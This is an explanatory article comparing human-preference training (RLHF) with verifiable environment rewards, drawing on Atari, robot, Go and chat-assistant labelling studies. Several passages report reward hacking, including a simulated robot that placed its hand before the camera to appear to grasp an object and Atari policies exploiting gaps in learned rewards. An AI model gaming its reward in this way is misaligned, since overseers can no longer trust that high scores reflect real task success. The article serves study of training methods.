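# Human feedback and crowdsourced labels as a training signal for AI, compared with reinforcement learning from environments

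## Human judgements and environment rewards as training signals

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of chat assistants and coding tools use it in the later stages of building a language model, after the model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text.

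In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training score comes from people, who compare the system's outputs and choose the one they prefer. This method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The score can also come from the environment in which the system acts. It may depend on the points won in a game, whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether a piece of software passes its tests. When a program checks the result, language-model developers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many current models are trained with both methods, so developers have to decide how much to rely on each, and for what.

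### Policy, reward and episode

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the vocabulary of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the reading, such as "on below 70, otherwise off". The reward is +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 when it is not. An episode is one complete run, from the starting temperature to the end of the trial. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings about. Over many episodes, training shifts the policy towards the actions that led to reward. The designer specifies what counts as success but never when to switch the heater on.

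In general, a policy assigns a probability to every possible action in every situation, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward over an episode. The probabilities matter because training could not discover better actions if the policy always took the same one in a given situation.

A language model is already a policy in this sense. The situation is the prompt plus whatever text the model has produced so far, and the action is the next token. A chat episode usually consists of one prompt, one response and one score at the end. Lambert explains that RLHF treats the whole response as a single action, although it may be hundreds of tokens long. Models that edit files, run programs or use websites have longer episodes, with many steps before they receive any score. Such a setting, together with the tools the model may use in it, is called an environment. A task is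 one instruction to carry out in the environment, and a grader is whatever scores the attempt.

### Why imitation is not enough

A model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had no further training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with an executive order, an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, named Bush, added his dates in office and stopped.

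Part of that difference comes from more imitation. People (or now, often, other models) write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and nearly every later method starts from it.

Learning from demonstrations has clear limits. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, that a fixed set of them does not adapt when requirements change, and that qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy. Saying which of two answers is better is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A demonstration also shows the model only one acceptable response, with no information about which other responses are bad, or how bad.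 And a model that copies worked solutions learns methods somebody has already written down. If a better method exists, imitation does not push the model towards finding it, whereas a score on the result does.

### The forms the signal takes

Demonstrations are the most laborious form of human signal. RLHF mostly uses comparisons, in which a rater sees two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the best. The recorded choice is called a preference label. "Rater" here means anyone whose judgement a developer collects, including paid contractors, professors and ordinary users. Raters can also score an output on a scale, which seems to give more information than a comparison, but one person's 7 is another person's 5. Developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for almost nothing, since users press the buttons while doing something else. But each press rates a single answer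 with no alternative beside it, and only some users bother. In the most careful form of rating, people mark every step of a worked solution as correct, neutral or incorrect.

Environment rewards differ mainly in how often they arrive and how much they cover. A game score may change many times in an episode, so the policy gets credit soon after a good move. A reward for a correct answer arrives once, at the end. The checker compares the final answer with a reference answer and has to accept equivalent forms, such as 0.5 where the reference has 1/2. Rewards from software tests also arrive at the end. The tests run the program on chosen inputs and check its output, so they cover only the inputs that somebody thought of.

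### RLHF, step by step

The process begins with a model that can already follow instructions. The model generates several responses to each of a large set of prompts, and raters compare them. Training the model by trial and error generates far more responses than people could read, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would choose. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number for a given prompt and response.

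What connects that number to the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The right-hand side depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Adding 100 to every score would leave these predictions the same, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning by itself.

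The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce a loss, which for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scored one response 1 point above the other and the rater chose the higher-scored response, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other response, the loss is 1.31, and the procedure moves the two scores closer together or swaps their order. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle where they best predict the raters' choices.

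Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No rater needs to be present. But the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to the kind of response that raters saw, and a policy that trains hard against it can wander off to strange responses that score well for bad reasons. For this reason the standard objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

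$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. If a response has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty lowers its reward by $\beta \times \log 10$, or about 0.23 points when $\beta$ is 0.1.

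How much $\beta$ matters is easier to see from the exact solution, which both Lambert and Liu and colleagues derive. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time (odds of $e$ to 1), exactly as often as the raters would prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are $e^{10}$ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. The policy now almost always gives an answer that raters only mildly prefer, and it does so even if the one-point gap was the reward model's mistake. Amplifying such mistakes leads to over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

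Computing the exact solution is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible response. Developers instead approach it through small updates, for a long time mostly using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move at each update. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the formula for $\pi^*$ to train the policy on the same preference labels without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

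### RLVR, step by step

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute's models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards under that name, as the last stage of training after demonstrations and preference labels. In this method, a program replaces the reward model. The best-known way to update the model from the program's results is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

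A raw score does not show whether an attempt was good for that particular question, because a pass on a very hard problem is more informative than a pass on an easy one. PPO handles this by training an extra model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the score, and it credits each attempt with the difference between its actual and predicted scores. GRPO avoids the extra model by having the policy make a group of attempts at the same question and using the group's average score as the prediction.

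So, for one question, the policy generates $G$ attempts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). The grader gives each a reward $r_i$. In the common pass/fail version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Each attempt then gets an advantage, the number that fixes how hard training pushes on it and in which direction:

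$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each pass gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433$, about +1.73, and each failure gets $(0-0.25)/0.433$, about −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in the denominator gives values slightly closer to zero.) If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

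Training now raises the probability of every token in the attempts that passed and lowers it for every token in those that failed. All tokens of an attempt share one advantage. This is crude: a muddled step in a solution that happened to end well goes up along with the good steps, and the method relies on averaging over many attempts to sort the two apart. To keep any single update small, GRPO borrows a device from PPO. If $\rho$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the attempt was generated, the quantity to maximise is

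$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, making a token from a passing attempt more likely brings no further gain once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. The policy then makes new attempts and the cycle repeats.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing about the task from that group. This happens often. At a pass rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of 8 contain a success, compared with about 47% of groups of 64. At a pass rate of 20%, 83% of groups of 8 are mixed, and at 50% nearly all are. Lambert reports that many developers therefore sample several attempts at each problem before training, 16 for instance, and keep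 the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Some continue filtering during training, since some useful problems become too easy as the policy improves.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which almost all attempts agree, and a variant named Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. In the example above, that would give +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert notes a drawback, which is that a hard question that only one attempt got right then receives less weight. The drift penalty is also optional here. *DeepSeekMath* included it, but many recent projects leave it out, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. Lambert's reasons are that RLVR runs are longer, so the policy needs room to change, and that a checked answer is less prone to over-optimisation than a reward model's score.

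The choice between GRPO and PPO does not separate the two methods, because either algorithm's update rule can use numerical rewards from any source. In *DeepSeekMath* itself, the rewards for GRPO came from a learned reward model, and PPO works well with a program as grader.

### Where human judgement enters

Environments also depend on human judgement. People write the mathematics problems and their reference answers. They also write the tests and decide how to score them, for example by giving 1 for passing every test and 0 for passing only most of them. In fields without a single right answer, experts write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a grader to apply. Human feedback and environment rewards therefore differ in when human judgement enters. In RLHF, people judge outputs that already exist, and a reward model generalises from those judgements to new outputs. In an environment,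 people decide beforehand what will count as success, and the grader applies their decision to each output.

A rater who judges an output after it is produced can catch a problem nobody foresaw, which a test suite written beforehand cannot do. But the rules in a test suite are explicit, so a developer can read the tests, find the faulty one and repair it, whereas a faulty tendency in a reward model is hard to locate among billions of parameters.

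### Reliability, validity and yield

The same three questions apply to any training signal, whichever way the judgement got in.

A label is reliable if it comes out the same when a second rater sees the same pair of answers, or when the first rater sees it again a month later. The usual measure is inter-rater agreement, the rate at which two people judging the same item give the same answer. Liu and colleagues describe how to include differences between raters in the Bradley-Terry formula by multiplying the reward gap by a number for each rater's consistency. With a gap of 1, a rater with a consistency of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, a rater at 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time, and a rater at 0 chooses at random. More labels can average away this random error. But raters also differ because they want different things, and then the average may not match what any of them wants.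 A program that compares two numbers has neither problem, though programs that depend on timing or a network connection can still vary from run to run, and so can a language model acting as grader.

A training signal is valid if it tracks what is wanted. A signal can be perfectly repeatable without being valid, as when a thermostat's sensor hangs next to a lamp and gives the same reading every evening while the room stays cold. Similarly, raters may consistently prefer the longer or more flattering answer, and tests may consistently pass a program that does not work. Training makes such gaps worse because it searches for whatever scores well. With graders, the result is called reward hacking, which means the policy earns the reward without doing what the task was meant to require.

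A training signal's yield is how much it teaches for its cost, which can include raters' wages, experts' hours, and the computing needed to generate attempts that may all fail. In either method, a single verdict carries at most one bit of information, whether it is a choice between two answers or a pass or failure. It carries the most when the outcome was hard to predict. In the analysis of Liu and colleagues, the information in a comparison grows with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that the rater picks the first answer. The same expression gives the variance of a pass/fail reward at pass rate $p$. Both quantities are highest when $p$ is one half and fall to zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The methods differ in what each additional verdict costs. Every new preference label takes a few more minutes of a person's time, while a task that already has a grader can keep producing informative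 verdicts for the cost of computing alone, until the policy solves it every time.

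## Atari games and simulated robots: human comparisons against the built-in score

Comparing human judgement with an environment's reward requires a task that supplies both. Video games do, because the game keeps score and a person can watch two short clips of play and choose the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tested the two signals on seven games for the Atari 2600 console and eight tasks with simulated robots. They hid the score and measured how much of it a policy could still earn when it learned only from human comparisons. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to the comparisons, and RLHF for language models later adopted this type of reward model.

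### The same tasks with three signals

One set of runs trained the policy on the true score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A second used labels from people who compared clips. A third used simulated labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher score. Simulated labels contain no human error, so if a policy does worse with them than with the score, the drop comes from replacing scores with choices between clips. Any further drop with human labels comes from the raters' mistakes or from their wanting something other than a high score.

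Most raters were contractors who did not know the algorithm, though one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. Raters read a short description of each task and played each Atari game for five minutes before rating it. They then watched pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and picked the one in which "better things happen", judging only what the clip showed. They could also declare a tie or answer "can't tell", and the researchers discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Each robot task received 700 human labels and each game 5,500, which took raters between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task.

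Labelling and training happened at the same time. As the policy played, the system sent pairs of clips to the raters, the reward model trained on their answers, and the policy trained on the reward model's latest scores. The raters compared whole clips, but the reward model scored each step, so the policy received a reward at every step. The Bradley-Terry formula used the sum of these scores over a clip in place of the single response score.

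The researchers also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives the adjusted probability as $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, where $\hat P$ is the formula's prediction. Because this is never below 0.05, a single label can add at most about 3 to the loss. Without the adjustment, a label that contradicts a ten-point gap in predicted reward would add 10.

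A set of 5,500 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, covers 275,000 steps. That is about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a training run, so the reward model had to generalise to the rest.

### Results by task

The eight robot tasks included making a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant" travel to the right, and balancing a pendulum. On all eight, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward, though progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model assigns reward to whatever usually comes before success, so the policy gets useful feedback earlier. Human labels ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective, depending on the task.

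The Atari games were harder than the robot tasks. On BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to training on the built-in score. On Seaquest and Qbert, the policy trained on simulated labels ended up near the same level but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout it never caught up, but it improved a good deal and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. On Qbert the policy trained on human labels never cleared the first level, perhaps because a clip of under two seconds is hard to follow in that game. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write more bluntly than the paper in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, that the method "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout.

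Each result from human labels comes from a single run, while the other curves average three or five runs, so small differences between human and simulated labels on any one game mean little.

Human labels clearly beat the simulated ones on two tasks, one of which was the ant. The researchers told raters to look first for a robot standing upright, and only then for the one moving faster. The true reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it worked less well. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the researchers, who chose the priority that the raters applied.

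The other was Enduro, a driving game about overtaking other cars. A policy that steers at random hardly ever overtakes, so it could learn little from the score or from labels derived from the score. The raters tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards overtaking. Giving credit for steps towards a goal in this way is called reward shaping. The policy trained on their labels outscored the one trained on the score, and Leike and colleagues call its results superhuman. But the comparison depends on the learning algorithm, because the raters' labels made up for poor exploration, which a different algorithm could also fix. Christiano and colleagues used an algorithm that explores Enduro badly, and they note that an older one, DQN, reaches comparable results when it learns from the score. When Ibarz and colleagues switched to DQN, 6,800 simulated labels gave an Enduro score of about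 1,600, compared with 0 from 5,500 labels in the 2017 work.

Shaping can also go wrong. Ibarz and colleagues collected human labels on nine games and found them better than simulated ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not reduce the score, and the policy became passive. Raters also favoured clips where the policy seemed to be exploring in some direction, and this trapped it in repetitive movements that made no progress. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were plain mistakes, which did little damage in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

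The follow-up also reports the final game scores of two policies that started from the same recordings of an expert player. One then trained on 6,800 simulated comparisons, plus some that the system generated by preferring the expert's clips to the policy's. The other trained on the game's score.

| Game | Trained on comparisons | Trained on the score |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
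| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the built-in score did better than training on comparisons in seven of nine games, and human error does not explain the gap. Part of the reason is that the comparisons covered less than 1% of the policy's play. Another part is that a comparison does not record how much better one clip was, so the label is the same whether a 10-point clip is compared with one worth 11 points or one worth 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, bringing divers to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies. The comparisons did not capture this difference well, and the policy stayed underwater and kept shooting.

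### The backflip

Matching an existing score has little practical use. Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours that the environments did not score, and this time they did the labelling themselves. They trained the hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour. They used another 800 to teach a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an Enduro policy to stay level with the other cars, although the game rewards overtaking them.

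OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip learned from human feedback with one trained on a hand-written reward function. The evaluator spent under an hour on labels while the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers spent two hours writing their reward function, which multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height, the effort in its joints and its backward slide. It also produced a backflip, but one they judged "less elegant".

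### Labels have to keep up with the policy

Christiano and colleagues normally spread the labels over the whole training run. For the Atari games, they collected 500 labels on the untrained policy's behavior, then gathered more at a decreasing rate, which fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would still influence it.

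To test whether the timing mattered, they tried collecting all the simulated labels at the start. The policies did badly, sometimes in odd ways. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Early clips show only a beginner's play, so as the policy improves it reaches situations that no rater has seen, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. If the model predicts too high a reward, training steers the policy towards those situations.

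Labels from later in training do not solve the problem by themselves. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new policies against them from scratch. This did not help significantly in any game, and it made the results much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. A new policy explores differently from the old one and finds other gaps in the reward model. When labelling continued during training, such gaps were temporary, because raters soon saw the new behaviour and marked it down.

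RLHF for language models uses a drift penalty to guard against the same weakness. That penalty would not have helped here, because the 2017 policies started from random play and had to move far from it.

New labels help only if the rater can see what is wrong. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. More labels from the same camera angle would have rewarded this behavior again. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

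### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's programs for the board game Go, from the same period, offer a different contrast, between learning from records of human play and learning only from wins and losses. The early versions used a network that first learned to predict the moves in a collection of games by top amateurs, which Quanta Magazine (2017) puts at 100,000 games, and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

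Zero's network looks at a board position and outputs a probability $p$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, a search tries out 1,600 continuations, using the network to decide which look promising, and produces improved move probabilities $\pi$. At the end of the game the rules give the result, $z = +1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. Training then minimises

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

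The first term pulls the estimate towards the real result, and the second pulls the network's moves towards those the search favoured. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated program.

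| Program | Learned from | Record | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | Beat the European champion, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Zero's method plus human data and features | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |

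The version of Zero in the table trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. A smaller version overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, whereas Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, the smaller version beat Lee 100–0.

The gap of 1,446 points between Lee and Zero overstates what dropping human games achieved, because Zero's network was also better designed. In a separate test on identical training data, two changes to the design added about 600 points each. Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the human data. Silver and colleagues trained a network of Zero's design to predict human experts' moves. It was stronger than the self-taught player at first and always predicted human moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Master, which shares Zero's algorithm and design but also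 used human data and hand-made features, finished 327 points behind Zero.

AlphaGo used human games as demonstrations to imitate, and did not test learning from human judgments, such as which of two moves was better. The difference matters because a rater may recognise play that is better than their own. In Enduro, the policies trained by Ibarz and colleagues beat the expert whose recordings they had started from, whether the labels came from people or were simulated.

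Human raters probably could not have trained a Go program to the strength that self-play reached. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known, and a rater who judged by the established sequences might well have rated the new ones lower.

### What games offer

Go suits environment reward unusually well. The rules determine the winner exactly and winning is the only goal, so the reward always matches what the designer wants. An Atari score is just as exact but may leave out things people care about, such as the deaths in Montezuma's Revenge. The rewards for simulated robots are hand-written formulas, which can completely fail to capture the intended behavior. *PEBBLE* (2021), a later method for learning from comparisons, reports that a simulated walker earned the maximum reward while walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

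A built-in score can also be computed repeatedly at little expense, whereas human comparisons take raters' time. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a rater makes 750 comparisons per hour. At that rate, judging each of AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games once would take more than 6,500 hours, even if a rater could judge a game of Go as quickly as a two-second clip. Labour was already the larger expense in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about \$25 for computing and \$36 for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage.

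Finally, the simulator is perfect because the game inside the computer is the real game. Zero's search could try a move, follow the consequences and take it back, and whatever it found would hold in a match. What a robot learns in simulation may not work in the real world, because real floors and joints differ from the simulated ones.

### Preference-based control since 2017

Later methods need far fewer labels. *PEBBLE* has the policy try varied movements before anyone rates it, and rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. It taught the hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons. With 1,400 simulated labels, it matched training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks.

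Simulated labels have since become the norm. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark from simulated raters with human-like faults because human raters would cost too much, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) gives cost as the reason most robotics studies of this kind still don't use human raters. Simulated labels are a decent but uneven substitute for human ones. In seven simulated tasks, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. The whole difference comes from the walker, where the score on one of two datasets fell from 108.1 with simulated labels to 90.8 with human ones.

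Later work has also found the same weakness in frozen reward models. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that noisy labels, irrelevant features and incomplete observations all make it worse, and policies again earned high predicted reward but low true reward. Some researchers now combine the two signals on physical robots. *OHP-RL* (2026) trains a robot arm on a reward for completing the task and treats each correction by a person as a preference.

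## Paid labellers who ranked answers for the first chat assistants

Researchers could compare raters' choices in Atari games with the game's score. Summaries and answers to customers' questions have no built-in score, so the developers of the first chat assistants could judge their preference labels only by asking more people and measuring how often those people agreed. Detailed accounts of this work exist for three projects, two at OpenAI and one at the AI company Anthropic. The project teams supervised their labellers to very different degrees.

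### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. An earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked but its researchers thought fairly poor, partly because the labellers favoured text copied from the original. The new team therefore made many comparisons themselves before hiring most of their labellers, and based the instructions on their disagreements. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of weight: it should capture the essence of the post, be clear, be accurate, serve the same purpose, be concise and keep the original style. There was no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, so labellers were expected to learn this from practice and feedback.

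The labellers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing. They began with paid training in which they all judged the same set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

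Before seeing the post, a labeller read each summary alone and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. The labeller then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confidently they preferred one summary to the other. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team compare labellers, discuss difficult cases with them and dismiss the weakest. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

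Labellers compared the models' summaries with the ones that Reddit users had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on labellers' comparisons 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Length explains part of the difference, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their preference rates by about 5 points, but labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

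### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to nearly anything a customer might ask. They trained InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, mostly on prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website. About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs.

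Some prompts were sensitive, so candidates took a screening test in which they flagged toxic, sexual, violent or political text, ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, and looked for about 75% agreement on each and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech about. The final choice was subjective. In a voluntary survey that 19 labellers answered, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

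The labellers had to judge whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless. They put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about those. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one used in the final evaluation.

Each prompt had between four and nine outputs. A labeller scored each output from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked them all. Ranking $K$ outputs yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four outputs and 36 for nine. About 33,000 training prompts would therefore yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties.

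These pairs provide less information than the same number of separate judgements. An output in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so a labeller who misread it may have got all eight wrong. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of particular outputs that did not help it judge new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

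Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Some of this gain came from the demonstrations, but the rankings also added a good deal. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT in about 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size trained on demonstrations alone. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used for GPT-3's original training.

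InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on some measures and worse on others, so a preference for it does not show that it had become more capable in general. When it had to work from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But its scores on several standard language tests fell after reinforcement learning, and the researchers had to mix in some of GPT-3's original training text to recover most of the loss.

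### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, supervised their labellers far less. Anthropic invited experienced US workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. About 20 of them produced some 80% of the early data, so the researchers checked only those workers. They looked at the quality of each person's writing and the variety of their conversations with the model, on the theory that good writers would also have better judgement. They did not screen anyone on label quality. They later added workers from Upwork, who were easier to pay by the hour, but MTurk still supplied about 80% of the data because its workers were much faster.

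The workers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller one that they had checked closely. A worker chatted with the model about any task that could be done in text, saw two replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one, from which the conversation continued. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply.

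Workers also marked how strong their preference was. The team discarded the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. They collected about 162,000 comparisons, roughly four per conversation, with 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. Bai and colleagues came to regret that the provocation task always continued from the worse reply, because this made its conversations steadily more harmful and left few examples of a model handling a bad situation well.

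Labellers preferred the finished assistant's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise treating this result with caution. When prompts contained no worked examples, feedback training raised the two largest models' average scores on standard language tests but made small models worse.

### How often people agreed

Two people who choose between two answers at random will agree half the time, so 50% is the floor for these figures.

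| Project | Who was compared with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Labellers with each other, training data | 72% |
| Summaries | Labellers with researchers, training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Summaries | Labellers with researchers, summaries from one model | 77% ± 2 |
| Summaries | Researchers with each other, summaries from the same model | 73% ± 4 |
| InstructGPT | Labellers who produced the training data, with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
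| InstructGPT | Labellers who produced no training data, with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Anthropic's assistant | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

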